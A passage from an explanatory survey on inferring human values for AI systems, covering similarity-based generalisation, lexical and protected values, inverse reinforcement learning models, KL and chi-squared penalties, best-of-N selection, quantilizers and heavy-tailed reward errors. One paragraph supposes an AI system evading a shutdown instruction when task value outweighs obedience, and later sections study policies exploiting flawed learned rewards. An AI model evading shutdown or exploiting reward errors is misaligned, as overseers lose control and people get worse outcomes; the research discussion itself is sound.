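g(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p).

Suppose two familiar actions have values of −2 and −1. Humans judge their similarity to each other as p = 0.5 and a new action's similarity to each of them as g = 0.6, which gives a predicted value of −1.2 for the new action. A learner that sets g to 0.2 predicts −0.4 and badly underestimates the harm. A learner that makes an equally large mistake about p, setting it to 0.1, predicts about −1.6, which is a smaller error. Wynn and colleagues therefore expected mistakes about how new actions resemble familiar ones to matter most.

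To test this, they wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a coffee. Two hundred people judged how similar pairs of actions were, giving more than 20 judgments for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten aspects of value: morality, compassion, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, enjoyability, difficulty, and the effects on social status and popularity.

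The learner then faced a *bandit* task, in which it repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward for that action. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions and received a noisy version of its average human rating. It practised on 25 of the actions, and Wynn and colleagues then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback. They repeated the experiment with similarity measures from 20 language models, whose correlations with the human judgments ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

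Learners whose measure of similarity was more human-like generally chose better among the unseen actions. Human-likeness correlated positively with average reward for nine of the ten aspects, from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find difficult. As the theory predicted, it mattered most that the similarities between practised and unseen actions were human-like, with a correlation of 0.77 for morality.

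The learner's choices depended heavily on the similarity measure. Over 1,000 steps, it chose about 18 unseen actions rated below 50 for morality when it used the human similarity judgments, and 438 when it used a measure based only on the length of the descriptions. In separate simulations, using a sufficiently inaccurate measure was worse than ignoring similarity.

The safety result is less consistent. For morality and a few other aspects, more human-like learners took bad actions slightly more often during practice, although Wynn and colleagues found that most of these actions fell just below the cutoff of 50. The learners had to match average ratings from Americans online, so the experiment does not show how well shared similarity judgments would help in learning one person's unusual values.

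Later work suggests that language models do not automatically supply a suitable measure of similarity. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of 23 models with human moral judgments. In 18 of them, typical examples of care and typical examples of harm had similar representations, although one would expect them to be opposed. Li and colleagues then trained models on 251,334 human judgments in two ways. Training the models' answers greatly improved their explicit moral judgments but barely changed which actions they represented as similar. Training the similarities themselves improved the explicit judgments less but made the models better at resisting attempts to elicit harmful answers.

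*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested which measures predict how training a model on one value, such as honesty, changes its behaviour on others. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these changes, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the model's internal activity when it applied the values predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45. These results concern what models learn from training, not what people value, but they show that training on two values with similar descriptions can have quite different effects.

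### Lexical priorities and absolute prohibitions

Some values might not be smooth by any reasonable measure. Suppose the traveller gives safety *lexical priority* over cost, meaning that she compares trains on safety first and considers cost only to break ties. She prefers a £100 train with no risk of injury to a £10 train with any risk above zero, even one in a million. If the £10 train also has no risk, she prefers it. Her preference is not continuous, because it reverses when the risk reaches exactly zero.

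If risk can take any value between 0 and 1, no reward function can represent her ranking. At each level of risk, the £10 train must have a higher reward than the £100 train, which leaves a gap between the two rewards. These gaps cannot overlap, and each contains a fraction, so each level of risk would need its own fraction. But there are more levels of risk than fractions, since a list can include every fraction but not every number between 0 and 1. Realisability therefore fails for every reward class.

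A reward function can reproduce the ranking if risk increases in fixed steps. Suppose each step is one in a million and the whole range of fares is worth 1 unit of reward. Each step of risk must then lower the reward by more than 1 unit, so L is over a million. At ε = 0.1, a grid would need more than ten million intervals for risk alone.

Absolute prohibitions cause less trouble when it is certain which options break them. If the traveller would never take a train that strike-breakers operate, the learner can treat those trains as a separate group and assume smoothness within each group. The problem returns when it is uncertain who operates a train. If she refuses every train that has any chance of breaking her rule, she can hardly travel at all. If she refuses only trains with a chance above 5%, her ranking jumps at 5%. If she only likes a train less as the chance rises, she is making a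 trade-off, though perhaps a very steep one.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that AI systems need lexical priorities. Values are *Archimedean* if enough of a smaller good always outweighs a larger one. Suppose an AI system adds the value of obeying a shutdown instruction to the value of its task. If the task is valuable enough, the system does best by evading shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose comparing options on obedience first, and on the task only when obedience is equal. What counts as obedience depends on the instruction, so the system has no reason to cause a shutdown that nobody asked for.

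If there is a limit to how valuable the task can be, a large enough finite penalty has the same effect as lexical priority, so the argument for lexical priority is strongest when no such limit is known. Lexical priority can also make the task irrelevant under uncertainty, because ties almost never occur when every action has a slightly different chance of leading to disobedience. The designer has to assume the priority because a learner can't discover an infinite difference in value from choices. Any finite set of choices that fits a lexical ranking also fits a sufficiently large finite weight.

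### Protected values in experiments

Many people say they have values of this kind. Psychologists call a value *protected* or *sacred* if a person refuses in principle to trade it for anything else, and they call exchanging a sacred value for money a *taboo trade-off*.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on saving a boy's life or on other hospital needs. People thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time, even one who finally saved the boy. When the choice was between the lives of two children, they thought better of an administrator who deliberated for a long time. The value of saving the boy therefore seems to depend on how the administrator reached the decision, which a learner that compares only outcomes would miss.

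Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied real political commitments in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* by asking 601 Israeli settlers, 719 Palestinian students and 535 Palestinian refugees to respond to hypothetical peace deals. Among the settlers, 46% said it was never permissible to give up any of the land they considered Israel's. Each participant saw a deal that required giving up something many on their side held sacred, the same deal with an added material benefit, or a version in which the other side also gave up something sacred. Among people who treated the value as absolute, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, while the other side's symbolic concession reduced both.

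This conflicts with monotonicity as well as continuity, because adding something desirable made the deal worse. A learner could restore both by including a feature for whether an offer treats a sacred value as something for sale. But it would need that feature in advance, and people on different sides may disagree about which offers have it.

Other experiments suggest that the values people call absolute often are not. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that people who rejected all trade-offs often accepted some when the harm was small or unlikely and the benefit large, or after they had tried to think of counterexamples to their own rule. These exceptions are consistent with a steep but finite trade-off, but not with a lexical ranking.

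The way researchers ask can even reverse the result. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, measured people's willingness to make trade-offs by two methods. With one method, people with protected values paid less attention than others to the amounts at stake, as earlier studies had found, but with the other they paid more. Bartels and Medin attribute the difference to whether the questions drew attention to the forbidden act or to its consequences. In a separate experiment with war dilemmas, most people made gradual trade-offs between lives.

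A smooth reward function may thus describe many people who say they would never make a trade-off. But a learner that uses only one kind of question could mistake a steep slope for an absolute prohibition, or the reverse.

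## Assuming people choose according to a known model

Unlike the assumptions so far, which restrict what the traveller's values could be, a known choice model restricts only how her values lead to her choices. This is a normative assumption of the kind that behaviour alone cannot supply. By fixing the planner in advance, the designer rules out every pair with a different planner, including the degenerate ones, and decides which of the traveller's choices count as mistakes. The learner then infers which reward functions would lead to her behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate what unlimited demonstrations reveal under each of the standard choice models, and what happens when the model is wrong.

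### Perfect optimisation

The simplest model assumes that people always take a best available action. A learner that applied it to the gym-goer would have to infer that she values staying in bed.

Even when the model is true, demonstrations show only which actions are best. If the traveller always takes the 9:00 train, we can't tell whether the 10:00 is nearly as good or useless to her, and the difference matters when the 9:00 sells out. Skalse and Abate prove that, except when there is only a single choice between two actions, there are always reward functions that have the same best policies but rank the other policies differently.

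The learner can't always identify the best policies either. In the earlier example of direct trains, the traveller's bookings may fit both a reward function under which only the trains she takes are acceptable and one under which every train is. The learner can tell which is right only if the traveller sometimes takes each of the equally good trains.

### Noisy rationality

*Boltzmann rationality* extends the Bradley–Terry model to any number of actions and to plans with many steps. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward a person expects from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The chance that they take action a is

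P(a in s) = e^(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(s,b)),

where the sum covers every available action b. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. If three trains are worth 2, 1 and 0, a traveller with β = 1 picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With β = 3, she picks the best one 95% of the time. For two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

A related model, *maximum causal entropy*, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a choice between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections. Someone who knows they sometimes make mistakes may prefer the direct train, because one missed connection would ruin the faster plan.

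Under both models, the learner can infer from a person's mistakes how much worse the other options are. Skalse and Abate prove that with unlimited demonstrations, the learner can then work out how the person's reward function ranks every policy in that environment. The reward function itself remains ambiguous in two ways. Reward can move between the possible results of an action without changing the average, as in the earlier example of the early and late connections. It can also move between earlier and later steps so that the changes cancel, which is called *potential shaping*. Neither affects the ranking while the environment and the discount rate stay the same.

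### Which wrong models still work

Nobody follows these formulas exactly. A wrong model is harmless if the person behaves as it predicts someone with an equivalent reward function would. Two reward functions are equivalent if they give the same best policies or the same ranking of all policies, depending on which the learner needs. Skalse and Abate derive the exact conditions under which a wrong model is harmless.

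| Model the learner assumes | Finds the best policies if the person | Ranks all policies correctly if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | Fits the model exactly and takes every best action some of the time | No condition is enough, except in a single choice between two actions |
| Boltzmann rationality | Takes every action sometimes, and the best ones most often | Is Boltzmann-rational with any β |
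| Maximum causal entropy | Meets a condition with no simple description | Fits the model with any weight on randomness |

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can find the best policies if the person chooses the best option more often than any other, which is a fairly weak condition. Suppose the traveller picks the trains worth 2, 1 and 0 in 50%, 20% and 30% of cases. The learner correctly identifies the best train, but it ranks the worst train above the middle one, so it books the worst one when the best is full. The gym-goer doesn't meet even this weak condition, because she most often stays in bed in the morning.

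Skalse and Abate prove that for any choice model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, even a slight departure from the model can lead the learner to infer a reward function that ranks policies in the opposite order. In the earlier example of two trains that differ in reward by 0.01, the traveller picks the better one 50.25% of the time, so a shift of half a percentage point would make the other look better to the learner.

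This result is less alarming than it sounds, because Skalse and Abate measure errors relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. Confusing the two trains counts as the largest possible error, but it leaves her only 0.01 worse off. The danger is greater if she is much more error-prone than the learner assumes, since she could then have a strong preference and still choose almost evenly.

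Hong and Bhatia (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They identify assumptions under which the error in the inferred reward grows only in proportion to the error in the choice model, though they also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors. Skalse and Abate object that these assumptions require a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and that many of the results also need a mathematical condition that Hong and Bhatia do not show to be typical.

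### A small error in the discount rate

The standard models are especially sensitive to errors about how much a person discounts later rewards. Skalse and Abate explain why with a three-state example, restated here as a journey. A traveller can go straight home or visit a friend on the way. The visit is worth 1 to her, and the direct and onward journeys are worth 0. A reward one step later is worth 0.96 as much to her, but the learner assumes 0.95.

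If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she visits her friend 73% of the time. The learner correctly infers that this plan is worth 1 more than going straight home. But her choices do not reveal how that value divides between the visit and the onward journey. A reward function that gives the visit 191 and the onward journey −200 fits just as well, because

191 − 0.95 × 200 = 1.

At her true discount rate, the same reward function gives

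191 − 0.96 × 200 = −1.

Software that learned this reward function and then planned with her true discount rate would take her straight home.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the error is, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where two functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, the greatest possible distance. If the learner assumes a discount rate that is even slightly wrong, it cannot be guaranteed to infer a reward function less than 0.5 from the true one, whatever discount rate is used to compare them. A slight error about where actions lead has the same effect.

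The example depends on large rewards that almost cancel. With a discount error of 0.01, the reward moved between steps has to be over 100 times the preference it reverses, so a modest limit on the size of rewards would rule out the example. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the reward class can remove the problem. For instance, if only one step can ever earn a reward, no reward can be moved between steps. The true reward function then has to be in the restricted class, so the designer must make assumptions about values as well as choices.

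A learner can also go wrong with ordinary rewards when delays are long. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between 1 unit now and a prize 100 steps away. At her true rate, the prize is worth about 59 units when it arrives. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.95 infers that it is worth 169, and would give up 100 units to get it for her immediately.

### Models with named biases

A designer can also build known human biases into the choice model. Experiments suggest that people discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures their impatience. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show how this can produce someone like the gym-goer. Buying a gym membership costs her 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefits one step after that are worth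 30. With k = 1, the plan looks worthwhile at the start:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Once she has paid, exercising no longer does:

−16 + 30/2 = −1.

So she buys the membership and goes home. Every form of discounting can cause such reversals except exponential discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor.

A more realistic model of how people choose does not necessarily let a learner identify more about their rewards. When people discount the future in any way other than exponentially, their earlier and later preferences can conflict, so the designer has to decide what the best policy means for them. Skalse and Abate prove that under any such discounting, people's behaviour does not in general reveal enough about their rewards to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the learner has the right choice model.

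In other cases, a bias the learner knows about can help. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person who can reach either of two rewards by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An overoptimistic person heads for the larger reward, which does show their preference, but the learner benefits only if it knows that the person is overoptimistic.

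A choice model must also specify which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who could not properly evaluate a cheaper product. A robot that doesn't know this concludes that the shopper values the flashy packaging of the product they bought. In the worst case, the robot treats the best choice the person could make as the worst, and learns the opposite of their values. Some errors about the options do much less harm, so a designer who is unsure could err in the safer direction.

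### Learning from a person who is still learning

The models so far assume that the person knows what each option is worth. But someone new to a city has to find out which trains suit them, so their early choices may be poor evidence of what they value. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an AI system that watches such a person's choices but not the rewards they receive.

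The first assumption is only that the person has *no regret*, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. The system can then do well by copying the person's previous choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's total regret over T choices is at most f(T), the system's total regret is at most f(T) + 1. When there are several situations, the system copies the person's last choice in the current situation, and its regret is at most f(T) plus the number of situations.

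No-regret behaviour does not reveal the rest of the reward function. Suppose the traveller takes the same train from the first day. She has no regret whether that train is the only one worth anything to her or all trains are equally good. Any reward function the system predicts is wrong by a fixed amount at every step in at least one of these cases. The system can't tell which train to book if hers is cancelled.

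Boltzmann rationality supplies the missing information, because the person keeps trying inferior options at rates that depend on their value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the person follows the Boltzmann formula using their current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates converge to the truth. The system records the fraction p(a) of past choices that went to each option a, and estimates

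R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all options).

For the traveller with β = 1 who picks three trains about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, this gives rewards of about 1, 0 and −1. These are the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 minus their average, so the differences between them are unchanged.

Her early, uninformed choices distort the fractions, but their influence fades. If the total error in her own estimates grows no faster than √T, the system's average error over the whole reward function shrinks roughly as √(ln T / T). The bound gets worse as she chooses the least popular option less often. With β = 1, she would choose a train worth 10 units less than the best about once in 22,000 trips, so a person who seldom errs reveals little about bad options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that a person would need to know the exact value of every option to follow the Boltzmann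 formula perfectly, which is unrealistic given limited mental resources.

People may also never learn what suits them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person with confirmation bias. The more this person expects a good result, the more likely they are to mistake a bad one for a good one. The paper proves that such a person has a positive chance of choosing an inferior option forever. If the traveller trusts an unreliable train company enough, she may dismiss every delay.

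An observer may be unable to detect a bias from someone's choices alone. Suppose the traveller remembers half of all late trains as punctual, whatever she expected. If two companies are punctual 80% and 60% of the time, she remembers them as punctual 90% and 80% of the time. An unbiased traveller who started with the same beliefs, and whose companies really had those higher rates, would be exactly as likely as she is to make any given sequence of choices. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which traveller made them. Records of when the trains arrived would help, but they are not part of her behaviour.

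An observer can test for confirmation bias by intervening. If a train company that a traveller trusts runs late many times in a row, she will abandon it if she is unbiased and stay if she is strongly biased. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many late trains are enough to tell, if she already trusts the company enough. The observer must be able to make her trains late, and the test fails for some simpler biases. For example, a traveller who notices every late train but forgets some punctual ones reacts to a run of delays just as an unbiased person would. Whether an observer could identify confirmation bias without intervening is an open question.

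### Inferring some values from others

Every method so far starts from choices, but people care about many things they never make choices about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. We can confidently attribute this value to a stranger who has never seen a scorpion, because we assume the stranger cares about their health and knows that scorpions sting.

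De Font-Reaulx argues that people generate most of their values in this way, by reasoning about means and ends. An outcome o has an intrinsic value r(o), plus whatever it contributes to other outcomes x that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ_x [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x given o) − P(x given not o)].

The probabilities P are the person's own beliefs about what o would cause. Suppose Miriam regards having flu as 100 units worse than not having it, and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is worth 15 units to her. If she also dislikes injections by 2 units, it is worth 13. If she instead believes she is already immune, but still dislikes injections, it is worth −2.

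An ordinary reward function can record that Miriam values being vaccinated but not why. A learner that sees her get the injection might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It would then book her another, even after she had learned that the vaccine did not work against this year's flu. A learner that knew she got vaccinated to avoid flu would not do this, and it could also infer that she would welcome other ways of avoiding flu. De Font-Reaulx adds that the same reasoning applies to catastrophes that have never happened, for which no behavioural data exist.

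De Font-Reaulx does not prove a guarantee, but the formula suggests a possible one. The value of every outcome is a weighted sum of the person's intrinsic values, and the person's beliefs determine the weights. If the learner knows those beliefs and there are k intrinsic values, this is a linear model with k known features. The number of comparisons needed would then grow with k, however many outcomes the person might face.

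This would be a large gain if k is small, but nobody has shown that it is. The argument from natural selection suggests that people have many separate drives, and means-end reasoning does not reduce their number. De Font-Reaulx cites evidence from neuroscience that the brain computes expected values. This supports the general picture but does not show how many basic values there are or how closely people follow the formula.

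The learner also has to find out what people believe, because different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choice, as in the poker example. Some of those beliefs may be false. For example, someone might value smoking only because they think it is harmless. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should serve that value or the one the person would have if they knew the facts. The formula describes both values but doesn't determine which one the system should serve.

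### Learning the choice model from data

No existing choice model is accurate, so a designer might want to learn the model from data along with the values. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this is impossible from behaviour alone, even with a preference for simplicity. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) separates learning the choice model from learning the reward function. In principle, a learner could study people's mistakes in games where it knows the score they are trying to maximise, and then use what it learned to interpret their other choices. This replaces a specific model of error with the assumption that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties with their approach.

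Other studies found that learning how people fall short of optimal behaviour can make the inferred rewards more accurate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that this work assumes people's behaviour stays fixed, so it does not cover people who are still learning.

Each additional unknown in the choice model also lets more reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose the gym-goer buys a membership 73% of the time and, having bought one, exercises 27% of the time. The learner is given that buying the membership has a reward of −1, that going home has a reward of 0, and that β = 1. If it is also given that k = 1, the two percentages determine the other two rewards, which are −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits. If k is unknown, many other pairs of rewards fit equally well.

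| Impatience k | Cost of exercise | Value of the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 48 |
| 1 | 16 | 30 |
| 2 | 9.75 | 26.25 |

These differences affect what an AI system should do for her. If a treatment gave her the same benefits immediately at a cost of 28, it would be worth having in the first two cases but not in the third. Observing more gym visits of the same kind would not show which case is true, but observing choices with different delays could, because k would affect them differently.

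A model that includes more biases requires more varied evidence. If it can represent any bias, the degenerate pairs of values and biases become possible explanations of a person's behaviour again, and no amount of behavioural data can identify her values.

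## Assuming an existing AI model already behaves acceptably often enough

A learner that can't work out what every option is worth to the traveller may still serve her well if it only has to choose among sensible ones. If one in ten of the booking app's proposals suits her, the learner only needs to rank the app's proposals. It doesn't need to learn what she thinks of chartered jets, because the app never suggests them. This assumption is called coverage, and the alignment dimension theorem also relies on it.

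The assumption's main attraction is that developers can test it by sampling from a model they already have and checking the outputs. In practice, training from human feedback depends on a similar assumption. Lambert describes the learned reward as at best a stand-in for the real objective, and concludes that the method needs a strong starting model and some constraint on the training.

### Learned reward minus a penalty

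Developers usually train the new policy π to maximise

average of r̂(a) − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where the average covers the responses a that π gives. The first term is the average of the learned reward r̂, and the second penalises π for departing from the reference policy π_ref. The KL divergence,

KL(π, π_ref) = average of ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)) over π's responses,

is 0 if the two policies are identical and grows as π favours responses that the reference policy seldom gives. The number β sets how much learned reward π must gain to justify a departure. The best policy by this measure gives each response a probability proportional to

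π_ref(a) · e^(r̂(a)/β).

The exponential causes trouble when r̂ is wrong. In the earlier timetable, the app proposes each of 1,000 trains equally often. One worthless train has a learned reward of 1, and the learner values the rest correctly. Suppose 100 of the rest are worth 0.9 and 899 are worth 0.5. The penalty has to be weak enough for the learner to abandon the 899 mediocre trains and strong enough to keep it from booking the overrated one. The table shows what the learner books under different penalties and how much it loses on average compared with always booking a good train.

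| Penalty | Good trains | Mediocre trains | Overrated train | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 84% | 14% | 2% | 0.076 |
| KL, β = 0.07 | 93% | 3% | 4% | 0.046 |
| KL, β = 0.03 | 78% | 0% | 22% | 0.197 |
| χ², β = 0.04 | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0.011 |

No value of β brings the loss under the KL penalty below about 0.046. The last row uses a stronger penalty, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Apart from constants, it equals the new policy's coverage coefficient C, whose general formula is

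C(π) = average of π(a) / π_ref(a) over π's responses.

This quantity limits how far the learned reward can mislead the learner. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the average error of r̂ on π's responses is at most

√(C(π) × mean squared error on the reference policy's responses).

A χ² penalty therefore rises with the possible error, whereas the KL penalty depends only on the logarithm of the same ratio. If the reference policy gives a response one time in a thousand, a policy that always gives that response has a KL divergence of 6.9 and a C of 1,000.

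Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this penalty to learn from a fixed set of comparisons between the reference policy's responses. They combine it with a KL penalty by changing one line of a common training algorithm. If rewards range from 0 to R, their method can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, whereas a KL penalty alone allows e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, those factors are 21 and 485 million.

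They prove that the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of a target policy π* grows as

C(π*) · ln(|Π|/δ) / ε²,

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers. For methods that take the learned reward at face value, the requirement generally grows with the largest C of any policy in the class. In the timetable, a policy that spreads its bookings evenly over the 100 good trains has a C of 10, compared with 1,000 for one that always books the same train. Good coverage of good behaviour is then enough, and the data can leave bad behaviour largely unexplored.

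Even with coverage, the class must contain the best policy under the combined penalty, and people must choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. That model also multiplies the regret bound by e^(2R). With R = 5, this multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 485 million. The same paper proves that covering one good policy is not enough when no reward function fits people's preferences.

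### Choosing the best of N samples

Developers can also leave the reference policy as it is and select among its outputs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, give a formula for the result. Let F be the chance that a random output scores no higher than a given response, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. If there are no ties, best-of-N returns that response with probability

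F^N − G^N.

For the overrated train, F is 1 and G is 0.999. Best-of-10 books it 1% of the time, but books a mediocre train 34% of the time because the sample often contains nothing better. Best-of-1,000 never books a mediocre train but books the overrated one 63% of the time. The best choice, N = 37, loses about 0.04 on average.

In their 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most

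C/N + √(N × mean squared error).

The first term reflects the risk that the sample contains no good response, and the second reflects the risk of selecting an overrated one. Choosing N to balance these risks gives a regret of about (C × mean squared error)^(1/3), while the best possible method achieves about the square root of the same product. If C is 10 and the mean squared error is one in a million, the regrets are about 0.02 and 0.003. When no response is much more common under the target policy than under the reference policy, best-of-N can come close to the lower regret, but only if the developer chooses N well.

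Huang and colleagues also give a method that reaches the better figure in general. It draws N responses, calculates a threshold from their scores, and accepts a response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. This imitates the χ² policy without any training. For a fixed β, the guarantee does not get worse as N grows, because N controls only the amount of computation. The ideal β still depends on the coverage and the size of the errors, which the developer may not know.

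### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits the damage from a flawed reward by capping how much more likely any action can become than under a reference policy. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarises the results. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by learned reward and keeps the top ones that together hold a fraction q of the reference policy's probability. It then picks among them in the same proportions as the reference policy would.

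Let c(a) be any cost, zero or greater, that the learned reward omits. The quantilizer either drops an action or raises its probability from π_ref(a) to at most π_ref(a)/q. Its expected cost is therefore

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (π_ref(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) × the reference policy's expected cost.

With q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 100 times that of the reference policy. In the timetable, a 0.01-quantilizer picks at random from the ten trains with the highest learned rewards, including the overrated one. Suppose that train strands the traveller at a cost of £500. The app proposes it once in 1,000 bookings, for an expected cost of 50p. The quantilizer books it once in ten, for an expected cost of £50, which is the limit. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 100 trains and has an expected cost of £5.

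No policy that meets the same bound for every possible cost has a higher average learned reward than a quantilizer. If a policy gave some action more than 1/q times its reference probability, a cost that fell only on that action would break the bound. Under this cap, a policy maximizes average learned reward by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows, as a quantilizer does.

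A penalty for unusual actions may not provide this protection. The essay *when to use quantilization* points out that an agent with such a penalty subtracted from its reward can still settle on one fixed action, whose hidden harm may be unlimited. Every train in the timetable is equally usual, so such an agent would book the overrated one every time. With the KL penalty, the agent spreads its choices over several trains, but the table shows that it can still favour the wrong one.

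The same essay explains how to choose q. If the reference policy's average hidden cost is k, the quantilizer's guaranteed value is its average learned reward minus k/q. In the timetable, k is 0.001, counting the overrated reward but not the £500. The guarantee is 0.54 for copying the app (q = 1), 0.89 for q = 0.1 and 0.81 for q = 0.01. Lowering q improves the guarantee only while average learned reward rises by more than k/q does.

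The argument fails if ordinary actions have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden harms. The two may cancel out under the reference policy, but a quantilizer could lose the benefits and keep the harms. If both can be unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Two independent choices by a 0.01-quantilizer can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times more likely, and ten choices can make a particular sequence 10^20 times more likely. This does no extra harm if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each choice, but it could be disastrous if actions that are harmless on their own do harm in combination.

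### Heavy-tailed errors

The learned reward in the timetable could overrate a train by at most 1. Reward models for chatbots often have no such limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can then fail completely if large errors are common enough. They call a quantity X *heavy-tailed* if, for every s > 0,

e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. If the learned reward of the reference policy's responses is heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average learned reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the reference policy in the limit as ε goes to 0.

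For example, suppose all the app's proposals are equally good, but errors make their learned rewards exceed x with probability 1/x³ for any x ≥ 1. A new policy copies the app, except that it raises the chance of a learned reward above some threshold t to 10/t. This raises the average learned reward by about 15 whatever t is, but doesn't change the true reward.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | KL divergence | C |
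|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The KL penalty is close to zero because the policy changes its behaviour so rarely. With a light tail instead, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), the divergence in the last row would be about 10. A χ² penalty detects the change in this example, since C grows with t. But with a still heavier tail, such as 1/x^1.5, C falls towards its minimum of 1 and the χ² penalty fails too. The mean squared error is then infinite, so the earlier bound gives no guarantee.

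In the example, the new policy merely fails to improve on the app, but the same theorem applies to harm. If the harm from the reference policy's responses is heavy-tailed, some policies with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy do arbitrarily large harm on average.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase both the learned reward and the divergence. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

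Whether the reward's errors are independent of a response's true quality matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Suppose the learned reward is exact for outstanding responses but noisy for ordinary ones. The highest scores may then go to ordinary responses with large positive errors, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with extreme scores, and using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and other reward models may behave differently. Developers can remove heavy tails by capping the learned reward, but this distorts values that do have extremes. For example, a trading system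 with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

### How well selection works in practice

Huang and colleagues tested selection on questions with known answers. They drew 20,000 responses per question from small language models and used four reward models to select responses from subsamples. The table shows results for Phi-3-Mini with N = 8,192. Each cell gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with taking a single answer, first for best-of-N and then for the cautious method with its best β.

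| Reward model (parameters) | School mathematics | Mathematics and chemistry exams | Advanced mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
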